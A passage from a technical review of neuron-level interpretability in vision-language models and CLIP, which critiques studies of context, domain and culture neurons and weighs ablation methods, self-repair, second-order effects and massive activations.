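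"A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent" tests changed backgrounds more directly, using a small image classifier trained on four breeds of dog, each with its own usual background. From 50 neurons, MAIA selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed in any setting. A classifier that used only those 22 reached 83.7% accuracy on pictures that paired the breeds with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original model. This is good evidence that MAIA can find neurons less tied to backgrounds, but the classifier doesn't process language.

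*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to MAIA that generates pictures of an object with and without a suspected cue and compares the model's scores. Its tests showed that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds. This method can vary the surroundings while keeping the object, but the scores measure the whole model's response rather than that of individual neurons.

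Other researchers have separated backgrounds from objects using larger parts of an image encoder. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) identifies ten components per model that related to location but not to birds. Replacing each component's output with its average raised accuracy on the hardest pairing in every model. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a way of training CLIP's encoder to ignore most changes of background. The trained encoder could barely classify backgrounds.

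A unit's response to a background also doesn't determine how the unit affects the answer. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, changed the background texture behind objects and weakened the response of a fixed group of 384 units in an image classifier by 10%. The background then had more influence on the choice between one pair of classes and less on the choice between another pair.

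### Which cells researchers have filled

The table shows which combinations these studies tested and what they measured.

| | Measured | Object, usual surroundings | Object, other surroundings | Usual surroundings, no object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Decoder neurons | Yes | No | Yes, with noise in the object's place | No |
| Rott Shaham and colleagues | Single neurons, including CLIP's | Yes | In some experiments | Not systematically | Yes |
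| Lyu and colleagues | Sparse features | Yes | No | A few selected pictures | No |
| Vilas and colleagues | Vectors at image patches | Yes | Yes, on grey | No | No |

None of these studies reports one neuron's activation in all four cells for a vision-language model. For decoder neurons, the most important missing cell is the one that shows the object in surroundings that don't suit it. Without that cell, Wang and colleagues' method can give the same score to a neuron that responds to a dog anywhere and one that responds only to a dog in a park.

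*COOCo* already contains suitable pictures: 1,862 original photographs, the same photographs with the object removed, and thousands with an unexpected object inserted. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses COCO photographs with one object removed, to check whether a model still "detects" it from the context. For a laptop neuron, one could record activations for an office and a bathroom, each with and without a laptop. The pictures should also include an office in which the editor has replaced one laptop with another. If the neuron responds differently to this picture than to the original, it may be detecting the editing.

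## Neurons that separate image domains and cultures

Researchers can also look for context neurons by comparing groups of inputs. They collect questions about photographs from different cultures, such as Irish, Egyptian and Japanese ones, record how often each neuron fires for each group, and keep the neurons that fire more often for one group than for the others. This method requires no image editing and covers every neuron in a decoder at once. But the groups differ in many ways, so a neuron that fires more often for the Irish group may be responding to something other than Ireland.

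### Two scores for a preference

A neuron's firing rate in a group is the share of positions, across all the group's inputs, where its activation is above zero. Positions include both image patches and text tokens. The size of a positive activation doesn't affect the rate, so 0.1 counts as much as 10.

The entropy score first turns the rates P into shares that add up to 1, then measures how evenly they are spread over the groups:

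q_c = P_c / Σ P

H = −Σ q_c · ln q_c

H is 0 if the neuron fires for only one group. With three groups, it reaches its maximum of 1.10 when all three rates are equal. The margin score is simpler:

M = highest rate − second-highest rate

Here are three invented neurons:

| Neuron | Ireland | Egypt | Japan | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| B | 80% | 50% | 50% | 1.07 | 0.30 |
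| C | 40% | 36% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Low entropy and a high margin both indicate selectivity, but they rank these three neurons in opposite orders. C ranks first by entropy because it never fires for Japan, although its activity barely differs between Ireland and Egypt. B ranks first by margin because its activation rate is 30 points higher for Ireland than for the other two countries, although it is still active at half of all positions for those two. Neuron A, which ranks second on both scores, is probably closest to what most people would call an Ireland neuron.

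Neither score accounts for how strongly a neuron fires. A neuron whose activation is always about 1 for Japan and about 8 for Ireland has a rate of 100% in both groups, so its margin is zero and its entropy is at its maximum. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to the entropy score in text models and proposes comparing the whole distribution of activations instead.

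### Five kinds of picture

In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied the entropy score to LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. They used five image domains, each with its own set of questions: everyday scenes, medical images, driving scenes, aerial and satellite pictures, and documents. In each part of a model, they kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and assigned each one to the domains where its firing rate exceeded a threshold. LLaVA-NeXT's decoder had 2,120 neurons for aerial pictures and 423 for documents.

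They then switched off the neurons for each domain, in all parts of the model, and tested the model on that domain. The scores are out of 100:

| Domain | LLaVA-NeXT before | After | InstructBLIP before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 74.9 | 73.5 | 66.1 | 68.6 |
| Medical | 34.4 | 34.5 | 28.1 | 30.9 |
| Driving | 20.6 | 24.2 | 20.6 | 18.0 |
| Aerial | 42.5 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 33.6 |
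| Documents | 59.2 | 57.0 | 24.0 | 23.8 |

Four of the ten scores rose, and the largest fall was 4.0 points, for LLaVA-NeXT on aerial pictures. Huo and colleagues conclude that the two models make little use of the domain-specific information they have. They may be right, since switching off the aerial neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's image encoder changed the decoder's final vectors by about 50% but lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

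The gain on driving looks like a mistake. When the researchers switched off just the 13 driving neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's connecting layer, the decoder's final vectors didn't change at the reported precision, yet the score rose from 20.6 to 24.2. InstructBLIP's starting score is also 20.6, so perhaps someone copied that figure into LLaVA-NeXT's row, and LLaVA-NeXT's real starting score was about 24.

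Even a clear fall in accuracy would have been hard to interpret, because the table of scores has no results with random neurons switched off, or with one domain's neurons switched off for another domain's questions (document neurons for medical questions, for example). The prompts also differ between domains. The driving questions come with several images each and a special instruction about the model's role, so a "driving" neuron may respond to the format of the prompt.

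### Twenty-five cultures

*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2026) has a better design because it tests each set of neurons on the matching group and on all the others. The questions come from CVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about photographs from around the world, which labels each question with a country and a language. The researchers pooled the six Indian labels, the four Indonesian ones and the seven Spanish-speaking ones into three groups, which made 25 "cultures" with the 22 remaining labels. They used the English translations of all questions and answers to avoid finding neurons that respond to languages rather than cultures.

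Zhao and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Pangea 7B (a model built for wide coverage of languages and cultures) and LLaVA-v1.6 7B. They used about half of the questions (5,178) to choose the neurons and the other 5,196 to test them. They recorded every feed-forward neuron in the decoder on the questions from the first half that each model answered correctly. Each of these neurons has a gate, and they counted a neuron as firing when its gate value was positive. For each culture, they switched off the top 1% of neurons by setting their gates to zero at every position, then had the model answer the test questions again.

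They compared five ways of choosing the 1%, including their own margin score, ConAct. The appendices of the October 2025 preprint call it CAS, but the method and results are the same. ConAct assigns each neuron only to the culture for which its firing rate is highest. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of answers that changed at all.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Pangea | LLaVA |
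|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, matching culture | −5.52 | −4.33 | −1.39 |
| Accuracy, other cultures | −0.64 | −0.72 | −0.63 |
| Accuracy, random neurons off | −0.19 | +1.02 | −0.50 |
| Answers changed, matching culture | 12.61% | 12.99% | 9.58% |
| Answers changed, other cultures | 4.25% | 7.34% | 7.63% |
| Answers changed, random neurons off | 4.66% | 6.45% | 7.01% |

In Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, switching off the neurons selected for one culture clearly hurts performance on that culture, but affects the other cultures about as little as switching off random neurons. Comparing one culture's neurons with another's is more informative than comparing them with random neurons, because the same procedure selected both sets. Random neurons might be less active than the selected ones. They might also sit in different layers, but the preprint reports that random neurons matched to the selected ones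 layer by layer gave about the same results as the ordinary random set.

The small effect on other cultures follows partly from the high margin, which means that no other culture activates the neuron nearly as often. But a high margin doesn't guarantee a small effect. Neuron B has a high margin for Ireland, and switching it off could still considerably worsen the model's performance on Egypt.

The results depended heavily on the score used to select neurons. Choosing the neurons whose firing rate for a culture was furthest from their average rate lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 4.64 points on the matching culture and 1.31 on others, and did slightly better than the margin score in LLaVA. Choosing the neurons that fired most often changed 17% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers on both the matching culture and others, and raised accuracy by about a point in both cases. Entropy did no better at finding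 neurons specific to one culture. In LLaVA it produced the largest fall on the matching culture, 4.43 points, but accuracy on other cultures fell by 4.44.

The last selection step may be the cause of that, rather than entropy itself. The published procedure uses entropy only to choose a shared pool of candidate neurons. For each culture, it then selects the neurons in the pool with the highest firing rates. A neuron that fires often for one culture may well fire often for several, so the masks for different cultures could overlap heavily. An appendix to the preprint describes a different last step, which assigns each neuron to a single culture, so it is not entirely clear which version produced the results.

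### How much the numbers can bear

One percent of the neurons in Qwen2.5-VL's decoder is about 5,300. The margin score never assigns a neuron to two cultures, so the 25 sets together could cover a quarter of the decoder. Every neuron has its highest firing rate somewhere, whether or not it has anything to do with culture. If the neurons divided evenly, each culture would come first for 4% of them, and the study would keep the best quarter of those. The 1% is therefore a choice made in advance and says nothing about how many culture neurons there are. (For the same reason, one can't compare it with the estimated share of region neurons in CLIP.)

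Outside the three pooled groups, each culture has only 100 to 203 test questions, so a fall of 5.52 points means 6 to 11 fewer correct answers. If a culture has 120 questions, and switching off its neurons turns ten right answers wrong and three wrong answers right, accuracy falls by 5.8 points, with a standard error of about 3. Averaging over 25 cultures reduces the standard error to roughly 0.6. By this rough estimate, the gaps between matching and other cultures in Qwen2.5-VL (4.88 points) and Pangea (3.61 points) are far too large to be chance, but LLaVA's gap of 0.76 points could easily be chance.

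Results for single cultures are much less reliable. The preprint reports falls of 11.3 points for Romania and 8.6 for Ireland in Pangea, or about 17 and 14 questions. These falls are large enough to take seriously, but they are among the most extreme of many results, so a repeat would probably give smaller ones.

Zhao and colleagues also treated the six Indian labels as separate cultures in Qwen2.5-VL. Switching off each label's neurons changed accuracy on that label by between −3.0 and +4.0 points. The largest gain was for Marathi, with four more correct answers out of 101. The researchers suggest that removing some neurons can get rid of misleading cues, as pruning sometimes does, but chance explains a gain of four answers at least as well. They also read a fall of 2.0 points for Hindi, which is only two answers, as a sign of somewhat more specific neurons.

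The samples used to choose the neurons can be smaller still, because only correctly answered questions count. Pangea got 22 of its 101 Japanese questions right. With so few photographs, a neuron could seem specific to Japan because of something in three or four of them. The preprint notes that Pangea's Japan neurons behaved unlike the others and attributes this to the shortage of correct answers.

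The two positive results are not fully independent either, because Pangea's decoder started out as Qwen2 7B, the direct predecessor of the decoder in Qwen2.5-VL. So the method works well in one family of decoders and barely, if at all, in the only other family tested.

Zhao and colleagues expected something like this, because many neurons in Qwen2.5-VL (12.3%) and Pangea (9.6%) have firing rates that vary between cultures by more than their own average, compared with 0.03% in LLaVA. They describe the first two models as having high variance, but LLaVA's neurons vary slightly more in absolute terms. The average standard deviation of a neuron's rate is 2.0 percentage points in LLaVA, 1.7 in Pangea and 1.5 in Qwen2.5-VL. The Qwen family probably differs because it has many neurons that, like neuron A, rarely fire and fire unevenly when they do.

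### Which layers

The preprint places these neurons mainly in the middle and late layers in its introduction but in the early to middle layers in its results section, and the published version repeats the contradiction. The layer-by-layer counts fit the results section better. In Qwen2.5-VL, which has 28 layers, the neurons cluster in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0), with relatively few in the deeper layers. Neurons selected by the margin score are spread more evenly into the later layers than those selected by the other methods. The distribution in Pangea is much like that in Qwen2.5-VL. In LLaVA, the margin score selects relatively many neurons in layers 0 to 6, whereas the neurons with the largest difference from their average rate are mostly in layers 15 to 24.

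"Early to middle, depending on the model and the selector" is thus a fair summary of where the chosen neurons are, but it doesn't show which layers matter most for the answers. Testing that would have required switching off the neurons in one group of layers at a time.

### Context, objects or words

The selection would also pick up neurons for specific objects, although the word "culture" suggests the context hypothesis. Suppose that churches appear in 12% of the Romanian photographs, 5% of the Bulgarian ones and 1% of the rest. A neuron that responds to churches anywhere in the world will fire most often for the Romanian photographs and may end up in the Romania set. Switching it off will then hurt performance on the Romanian test questions more than on the others, because their images come from the same collection and show churches just as often. This would produce the same ablation result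 that Zhao and colleagues found, even if no neuron responded to Romania itself.

The same goes for any other difference between the collections, such as the share of questions about food or the habits of the photographers. Culture-specific objects are a harder case. A neuron for tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame and jaggery, responds to one specific thing, but nearly all the pictures that activate it will come from India.

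In the study's own example, Qwen2.5-VL saw a photograph of the sweet tilgul and had to choose the occasion on which people eat it. It correctly chose Makar Sankrant, and still did so with random neurons switched off, but it picked another festival when the neurons chosen by margin were switched off. Since all four options were Indian festivals, a neuron that only signalled "this is India" would not have helped to choose between them. The model therefore seems to have lost something more specific, perhaps the link between the sweet and the festival. But this is one selected question, and it comes from the Marathi set, where switching off the Marathi neurons raised accuracy overall.

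The English translations in this example also keep names such as "Makar Sankrant" and "Rakshabandhan", so a neuron that fires at Indian festival names in the answer options would count as an India neuron even if the picture had no effect on it. Answer options have caused problems in text-only models too. In a pilot experiment for *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), the vectors at the end of multiple-choice prompts grouped by the letter the model was about to choose, rather than by the subject of the question. The researchers therefore left the options out when they recorded neurons. Zhao and colleagues avoided letters by asking for the full text of the answer, but that makes the words in the options matter even more.

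However, a neuron that fires only at a single place name is unlikely to rank in the top 1%. If a prompt has 600 image patches and 60 text tokens, firing only at "Ireland" gives a rate of 0.15%, which is small compared with the ordinary variation between cultures. A neuron could still reach the top 1% by firing at every token after the name, since attention carries information about the name to later positions. Its rate would then be several percent, even if it didn't respond to the image.

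Evidence from text-only models suggests that neurons that seem to separate cultures may be responding partly to words. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) lists sparse features in Gemma 2 9B that are much more active for one region than for another. Their automatic descriptions include "British entities/individuals", "Locations in China" and "Language references", so at least some of these features seem to respond to names of people and places. Zou, Jiao and Hu argue in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that the "cultural neurons" of earlier work often mix cultural knowledge with responses to particular words.

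Zhao and colleagues report only what whole sets of neurons do. Looking at the photographs that activate individual neurons would settle part of this question. CLIP's region neurons got their name because researchers had checked that they respond to flags, clothing, maps and place names.

### A control for country names

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) studied six language models in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*. They used only text, although two of the models can also process images. Every question names its country, as in "What is a common snack for preschool kids in the UK?", so a neuron that merely recognises "UK" would look like a neuron for British culture.

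They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the right answer, using the same kind of gradient score that Schwettmann and colleagues had used for captions. Then they applied two controls. In the first, they removed the question, leaving only the instructions and the answer options, and subtracted each neuron's score on this version from its original score. This filters out neurons that help with the format of the task.

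For the second, Yamamoto and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 short reading exercises in which the answer is always a country and cultural knowledge doesn't help. In one, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, only the company in the first country replies, and the question is where he went. The researchers can insert any country. A model must detect the country's name and carry it through to the answer, which a name neuron would help with. They scored all neurons on half of the exercises and discarded the top-scoring 1% of neurons.

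To count as serving a single culture, a neuron also had to have a score at least half a standard deviation above its own average over 16 countries. This left, for example, 2,948 neurons for Iran in Gemma 3 12B.

The remaining neurons still affected accuracy. Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons that help with all cultures, and switching off 8,087 of these in Gemma 3 12B lowered accuracy on cultural questions from 64.2% to 37.9%. Switching off random neurons lowered it to 63.6%, and guessing gives 25%. The model still solved almost all of the unused reading exercises, so it could still handle country names, although the exercises are so easy that a model could probably lose some name neurons without failing them. Switching off the neurons for one culture usually hurt that culture most, followed by related ones. When the researchers switched off the Mexico neurons, Spain was the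 second most affected of the 16 cultures, averaged over the six models.

The top Iran neuron in Gemma 3 12B had a positive score on only 38% of the Iranian questions. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that it holds particular pieces of knowledge rather than a general signal for the culture, which should help with most of the questions. But the score measures a neuron's contribution to the answer, not whether the neuron is active. A neuron might respond to every mention of Iran and affect the answer only when the question is hard.

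Yamamoto and colleagues also tried the entropy method on Gemma 3 12B. The neurons it found had a negligible effect on cultural questions in English, much like the entropy results for Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers suspect that these neurons mostly respond to patterns of tokens in a given language.

### The same control with pictures

Nobody has reported this control for the CVQA neurons, but it would not be difficult. One could pair the reading exercises with a neutral picture, such as an empty office, insert each country's name in turn, and record firing rates as before. One could then remove from the Ireland set the neurons that favour Ireland in these exercises, replace them with the next in the ranking, and switch the new set off. If accuracy on Irish questions still fell by about as much, country names could not explain the result. A much smaller fall would mean that neurons responding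 to the name had caused much of the original drop.

That second outcome would be hard to interpret, because a neuron that responds to Ireland in every form, as CLIP's region neurons do for their regions, should also fire at the word "Ireland". The control would therefore discard the best candidates for context neurons along with the name neurons. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the discarded neurons also fire at Irish photographs when the prompt contains no Irish words.

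Country names are also only part of the text, so the control wouldn't detect neurons that respond to festival names in the answer options or to shop signs in the photographs. Recording the neurons while the model processes the questions and options without the pictures would identify the first kind. Blurring the lettering in the photographs would help identify the second.

None of these results show whether the neurons respond to Romania or just to churches. Another part of Yamamoto and colleagues' design would test this better than the country-name control. They chose their neurons with questions about food, work and sport, and tested them with questions about education, family and holidays. Zhao and colleagues split their questions roughly in half within each culture, so the same dishes and buildings can appear in both halves. If turning off neurons chosen with questions about Romanian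 food also lowered accuracy on questions about Romanian buildings, but not on questions about buildings elsewhere, the neurons could not just be responding to particular dishes.

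## What removing neurons can and cannot show

In the ablations of both caption neurons and culture neurons, a fall in performance showed that the model's output depended on the neurons, but it did not show what they respond to.

When switching off a neuron changes nothing, the result is even harder to interpret. Suppose "church" has a score of 10 and its nearest rival, "castle", has 8. Switching off a neuron that adds 1.5 to "church" leaves the answer the same, although the neuron did contribute. Measuring scores instead of answers would reveal this contribution, but it can still miss redundant neurons. If two neurons carry the same information and later layers need only one of them, switching off either one alone will have little effect.

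Later layers can also compensate for what was removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such self-repair after ablating single attention heads in several families of models. The repair was generally incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Part of it came from small sets of neurons, and part from the model's final rescaling, which can enlarge what is left of the running vector when a contribution disappears.

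Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that models appear to repair themselves after an ablation because units that already opposed the output oppose it less, not because the model reacts to damage. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict, and many later units pushed against the verdict even in the undamaged model. When the researchers weakened the signal from the main neurons, this opposition weakened in proportion. Of 81 later units, 68 responded linearly to the signal, and 52 of those opposed the verdict. The researchers had picked the 81 because their output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ in other units. Whether or not self-repair is a reaction to damage, the drop after an ablation can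 understate what a neuron contributed.

### Zero or the mean

Most of the ablations described so far set a neuron to zero. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have an activation of 6 for pictures with a church and 4 for all others. Setting it to zero removes this difference, but also removes a constant 4 that later layers may rely on. Answers about dogs could then get worse, making the neuron seem to matter for everything. Setting it to its average over many pictures, about 4.1 if churches are rare, removes the information about churches but leaves the constant nearly intact.

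The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use shows how far zero can be from neutral. They compare two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same street with and without a church. If a is the neuron's activation on the original, a′ its activation on the partner and m the midpoint between them, then setting the neuron to a value v is a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the other input. For the invented neuron, setting it to zero is a dose of 2(0 − 5)/(6 − 4) = −5. This goes far beyond "no church", and the neuron's value is not zero for either picture.

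Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries of the running vector in LLaMA2-7B, a text model, reach values around 10,000 times the typical size. Setting four of these entries to zero in an early layer cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75% and made its predictions of ordinary text useless. Setting each of the four to its average value instead left accuracy at 68.94%. These values hardly change with the text, so the model depends on them, but they carry almost no information about the input.

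Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deleting information from "spoofing", in which the replacement value gives later layers false or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. On a sentence-completion task in GPT-2, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean, for the median component. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so the figures for single neurons may differ. A neuron that is inactive for most inputs has a mean near zero, so the choice between zero and the mean matters much less.

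The mean also has a weakness, because it depends on which pictures the researcher averages over. If they are all church photographs, the invented neuron's mean is 6, and "ablating" the neuron on another church photograph changes nothing.

### Random, matched and cross-concept controls

Removing random neurons is a weak control, as it was for LLaVA's caption neurons, because most neurons barely activate. A matched control removes neurons from the same layers as the ones being tested, with similar activity on the same pictures and output weights of similar size. If removing those does as much harm as removing the supposed church neurons, the harm comes from losing active neurons of any kind.

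A cross-concept control tests whether the effect is specific. The researcher switches off the church neurons and asks about churches and bridges, then does the same with the bridge neurons. If switching off the church neurons lowers the score by 12 points on churches and 1 on bridges, and switching off the bridge neurons does the reverse, general damage can't explain the results. Zhao and colleagues used this design with 25 cultures. Comparing churches with bridges can't show whether the neurons respond to churches or to villages, because switching off village neurons would also affect questions about churches more than questions about bridges. To tell these apart, the second concept has to be something that shares the church's surroundings, such as a village pub.

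### Second-order effects in CLIP

In CLIP, the usual ways of measuring a neuron's effect work poorly even with good controls. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied a version with a 12-layer transformer as its image encoder. The image vector is the class token's final vector multiplied by a matrix, so a neuron's direct effect comes only from its activity at the class token. The direct effects of the feed-forward layers are almost the same for every picture, so they do little to distinguish a church from a dog. Ablating a single neuron also reveals little, because of redundancy and self-repair.

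The researchers therefore measured an intermediate effect, which passes from a neuron through later attention layers to the output. Suppose a neuron has activation pᵢ at position i. It adds pᵢ · w to the running vector there, where w holds its output weights. A later attention head h multiplies whatever it finds at that position by a fixed matrix V_h, weights it by the attention A_hi that the class token pays to the position, and adds the result to the class token. P then turns this into a contribution to the image vector. Adding up all positions and all heads in later layers gives the second-order effect:

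φ = Σₕ Σᵢ pᵢ · A_hi · (P · V_h · w)

Only pᵢ and A_hi depend on the picture. The part in brackets is a fixed vector for each head. Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 at a church patch and 2 at a sky patch, and a head's attention weights are 0.30 for the church and 0.01 for the sky. That head contributes 1.22 times its fixed vector. If the two weights were swapped, it would contribute 0.64 times that vector. A neuron can be very active at a patch and have almost no second-order effect if no later head moves its output to the class token.

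To test how much these effects matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages for every neuron in a layer at once, then measured how accurately CLIP classified ImageNet photographs. Layers 8 to 10 mattered most. Accuracy fell to 29.6% when they did this for layer 9. It was 52.3% when they instead set layer 9's neurons themselves to their averages and let the rest of the model run on the changed values.

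They attribute the difference to self-repair. Redundancy among the neurons of layer 9 can't explain it, since both procedures remove all of them. But the first procedure changes only the final sum and leaves everything else as if the neurons were still working, so the 29.6% measures how much information reaches that sum directly from the neurons. The 52.3% is the better estimate of how CLIP would perform without them.

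Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of pictures. For all the other pictures, replacing the effect with its average hardly changed accuracy, but replacing it only for the 100 pictures with the largest effects clearly lowered accuracy. This seems to support narrow labels for neurons, but ImageNet mostly tests whether a model can name objects. If a church neuron also responded weakly to village squares, losing those weak responses might not affect an ImageNet score, though it could affect the score on a test of recognising places.

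When the researchers replaced each neuron's second-order effect with a single direction, scaled for each picture, plus a constant, accuracy barely fell. The effect could have pointed in a different direction for every picture, depending on which heads carry it. In layer 9, the best single direction captured 48.2% of the variation in a neuron's second-order effects, compared with 11.0% for the effects of ordinary ablation. About half of the variation in second-order effects lies in other directions, which evidently matter little for naming ImageNet objects.

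### Describing the direction in words

CLIP places pictures and captions in the same space, so a weighted sum of phrase vectors can approximate a neuron's direction. Gandelsman and colleagues used an algorithm that picks a few phrases from a large pool and gives each a positive or negative weight. One pool held the 30,000 most common English words, and another held about 28,000 picture descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for ImageNet's classes. The table shows the four leading entries from each pool for four neurons, with the descriptions shortened. A minus sign marks a negative weight.

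| Neuron | Picture descriptions | Single words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | falling snowflakes; person in extreme weather; − bucket on a construction site; holiday service | snowy, frost, closings, advent |
| 600 | wiry, weather-resistant coat; sleeping bag; camper towing bicycles; Border Terrier jumping | tents, svalbard, miles, − mountainous |
| 2914 | stretch limousine; pinstriped suit; celebrity endorsing a brand; Bullmastiff's neck folds | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet |
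| 974 | − a race; − running dog; − fishing competition; hammerhead shark | runners, races, − dolphin, expiration |

The researchers conclude that the neurons are polysemantic, and neuron 2914 is a good example. Its strongest effects are on pictures of cars and boats, and no obvious subject covers limousines, motorhomes and a dog's neck. By contrast, "winter" is a reasonable context label for neuron 4, because snow, frost, Advent and a holiday service all belong to winter, and "closings" could refer to schools shut by snow. Neuron 600 could respond to both camping and terriers, or to the outdoors.

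Neuron 974 shows why single phrases make poor labels. "A race" has a negative weight in one pool, while "races" has a positive weight in the other. The algorithm approximates the neuron's direction with a weighted sum of phrases, so a phrase can get a negative weight to correct for others that overshoot. Accuracy approached its original level only with 128 phrases per neuron, so four of them are a small part of the description.

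To test whether the phrases describe something real, Gandelsman and colleagues used them to create pictures that CLIP would misclassify. For a task such as making CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, they took the 100 neurons whose directions best separated the two names and collected the phrases with the most weight in them. A language model wrote descriptions that combined a dog with those phrases and left out deer, and an image generator turned them into 100 pictures. The researchers removed pictures that contained a deer or had no dog. The table gives the average number of pictures, out of 100, that CLIP misclassified when choosing between the two names.

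| True object → wrong answer | Phrases from second-order effects | From effects of ordinary ablation | Words closest to the wrong name | From random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The random neurons are a useful control because their phrases also fill a picture with odd objects, but those pictures almost never fooled CLIP. So the descriptions predict some of CLIP's mistakes. However, most pictures did not fool it, and for birds and frogs the advantage over the closest words is no larger than the variation between repeats.

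The mistakes also don't show that the neurons mix unrelated concepts. The model might mistake a dog in a misty forest for a deer because deer live in forests, and that would be an effect of context. An error caused by an object unrelated to deer would be better evidence of polysemanticity. Each attack uses 100 neurons, so it can't show that a single neuron caused the mistake.

In another application, the researchers chose the 200 neurons whose directions lay closest to an object's name and averaged their activity at each point in the picture. The active area matched hand-drawn outlines of the object for 78.1% of pixels, slightly better than earlier methods. This is some evidence that neurons that push the image vector towards "dog" tend, as a group, to be active at the dog rather than around it.

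### Four units that LLaVA can't do without

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for the smallest number of neurons whose removal makes a vision-language model useless. They ranked neurons by how active they were while the model described photographs of ten kinds of object, then switched them off one after another, starting with the most active. LLaVA-1.5 7B collapsed after four or five neurons, depending on which part of the feed-forward layers they masked, and wrote strings of repeated characters or nothing. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect.

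The same few units caused the collapse for all ten objects, including dogs, cars and sofas, and the collapsed model also failed on questions without a picture. These units are all in the language decoder, in layers 1 and 30 of 32 (counting from 0). They therefore can't represent any of the objects. A cross-concept control would have shown this at once, but a researcher who tested only sofas could have concluded that five neurons were essential for sofas.

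The set of four comes from the 4,096 entries in a feed-forward layer's output, which aren't neurons in the sense used so far for decoders. The set of five comes from the 11,008 units inside the layer, which are neurons in that sense.

The four are probably the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B. Those occupy entries 1415 and 2533 of the running vector, appear abruptly in an early layer and fade in the last few. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 7B has its massive activations in the same two entries. Counting both entries once in an early layer and once in a late one would give four units. This is an inference, because Lu and colleagues don't give the numbers of their units, but it can be easily tested: if it is right, setting the four to their averages should leave LLaVA nearly unharmed.

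A constant can have such a large effect because attention depends on it. In LLaMA2-7B, later layers direct most of their attention to the positions that hold the massive activations. Removing these activations presumably redirects attention throughout the model, which would ruin every answer, whatever its subject.

CLIP-type encoders have something similar. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced unusually large vectors at a few background patches to fewer than ten neurons. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, but moving their activity to an extra position outside the picture left accuracy unchanged. The model needs this activity, but not at any particular place in the image. A search for neurons that matter for recognising churches could easily turn these up, because they matter for recognising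 images in general.

InstructBLIP 7B collapsed only after the removal of far more units, between 1,000 and 14,400 depending on the object and the part of the layer. The real difference between the models may be smaller, because Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's units by activity alone and InstructBLIP's by activity multiplied by gradient. A few crucial units could therefore be far down InstructBLIP's list. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that removing the sets they found is enough to cause collapse, but that smaller sets might also be enough.

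Switching off 17% to 30% of the units in LLaVA's image encoder had a different effect. The model still wrote fluently, but its descriptions no longer matched the pictures. Accuracy can therefore drop because the model no longer processes the picture properly or because it can no longer write, and reading the answers is often enough to tell which.

### Neurons that serve several tasks

Massive activations are a reason to rank neurons by something better than size. HONES, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in *From Heads to Neurons*, ranks them by how much their direct contribution to the correct answer depends on important attention heads. To disrupt a head, the researchers replaced its output with the average of the other heads in its layer. They used the heads whose disruption hurt the task most, 30 in LLaVA-1.5 7B and 25 in Qwen2.5-VL 7B. If c is a neuron's normal contribution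 and c_h its contribution with head h disrupted, its score is:

score = Σₕ wₕ · average of max(0, c − c_h)

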